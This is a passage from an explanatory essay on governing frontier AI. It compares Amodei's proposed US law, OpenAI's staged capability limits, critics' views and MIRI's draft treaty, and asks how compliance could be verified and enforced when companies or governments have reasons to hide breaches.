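Amodei doubts that voluntary promises are enough. According to Ya Libnan, he wrote on 30 November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He described the accord as having "advocated" steps similar to his own, a rather weak word for a promise his company had signed two months earlier.

He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. The government could block a model that failed its tests. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. It would also need adequate safeguards before training or releasing a model above certain capability levels.

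Such a law would change several parts of the earlier calculation. With evaluators inside the company, a breach would be more likely to be discovered, and the power to block a release would allow severe retaliation. A company would lose less ground by complying because its rivals would face the same limits. In February, Amodei's company dropped its pledge to pause on the grounds that competitors would race ahead, and a law that bound those competitors would answer that objection. He still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

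OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise the limits in stages, showing at each stage that they had safeguards for the risks of the next. UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain what would happen to a company that broke these limits, or what role governments would play.

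Measurement is also a problem. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a rough guide to the model's intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A company accused of crossing a shared limit could dispute the measurement, much as the Soviet Union disputed the purpose of its radar.

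David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning a powerful company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models can't. If an audit cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $20 million would spend half.

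Congress could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, though that would not satisfy people who worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas AI companies are openly asking for regulation in front of voters who already distrust them. Sacks may be right that Anthropic would benefit from its own proposal. That is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't show that a voluntary promise would work better.

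The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more hopeful about the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation has advantages because companies know their own systems best and can change a standard faster than Congress can. Those advantages are smallest when a company has a reason not to look for problems, because finding one would make it lose the lead.

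Other critics think even Amodei's law would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

The former CFIUS official offers a more practical standard for judging the accord. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In 2024, for example, CFIUS disclosed that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty for violating an agreement it had signed when it merged with Sprint. The accord's auditors and board committees are a start on monitoring, but outsiders have little ability to verify compliance and no ability to enforce it. The official also points out that the accord doesn't change the companies' commercial incentives.

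The government could build on the December dates without waiting for a comprehensive law. For example, it could require an audit from any company that wants a federal contract, and write the deadline and the penalty into the contract. Halden would then know in advance what it would lose by missing the deadline.

### When a government protects its own developer

A law passed in the United States or China would not bind developers in the other country. ABC News reports that Amodei thinks the two countries could most easily agree to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

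The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 needed in 2022. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

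MIRI assumes that members of its proposed treaty would not trust one another, so the treaty does not depend on their reputations. Governments would move AI chips into registered facilities where inspectors could check how developers used them. Even a cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, would be large enough to monitor. The approach resembles the ABM Treaty's limits on large radars, but a radar's location reveals much more than a chip's does, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing. A small group of researchers could still work on better methods with very few chips, and MIRI acknowledges that such improvements could make its limits less effective.

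The draft would also let members respond to a dangerous project with trade restrictions and other sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy its facilities, even in a country that had never signed. In the worked example's terms, MIRI is trying to push the chance of discovery close to 1 and make retaliation far larger than any possible gain. It also wants to stop the project before it succeeds, because punishing a country afterwards would be useless if the project had already produced an uncontrollable system.

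These threats would be most believable against a country that imports its chips and has no nuclear weapons, and least believable against the United States or China. Neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war, and economic sanctions failed to make Russia leave Ukraine.

A government might also want to hide its own developer's breach, perhaps because the company is working for the armed forces or because the government wants the country to stay ahead. Customers and staff might never learn of a secret project, and those who did could face prosecution for revealing it. Pressure that might work on a company acting alone would then have to work on the state that protects it. If both governments were cheating, they might even prefer to stay silent about each other's violations, as Washington and Moscow did when their underground nuclear tests leaked radiation across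 borders.
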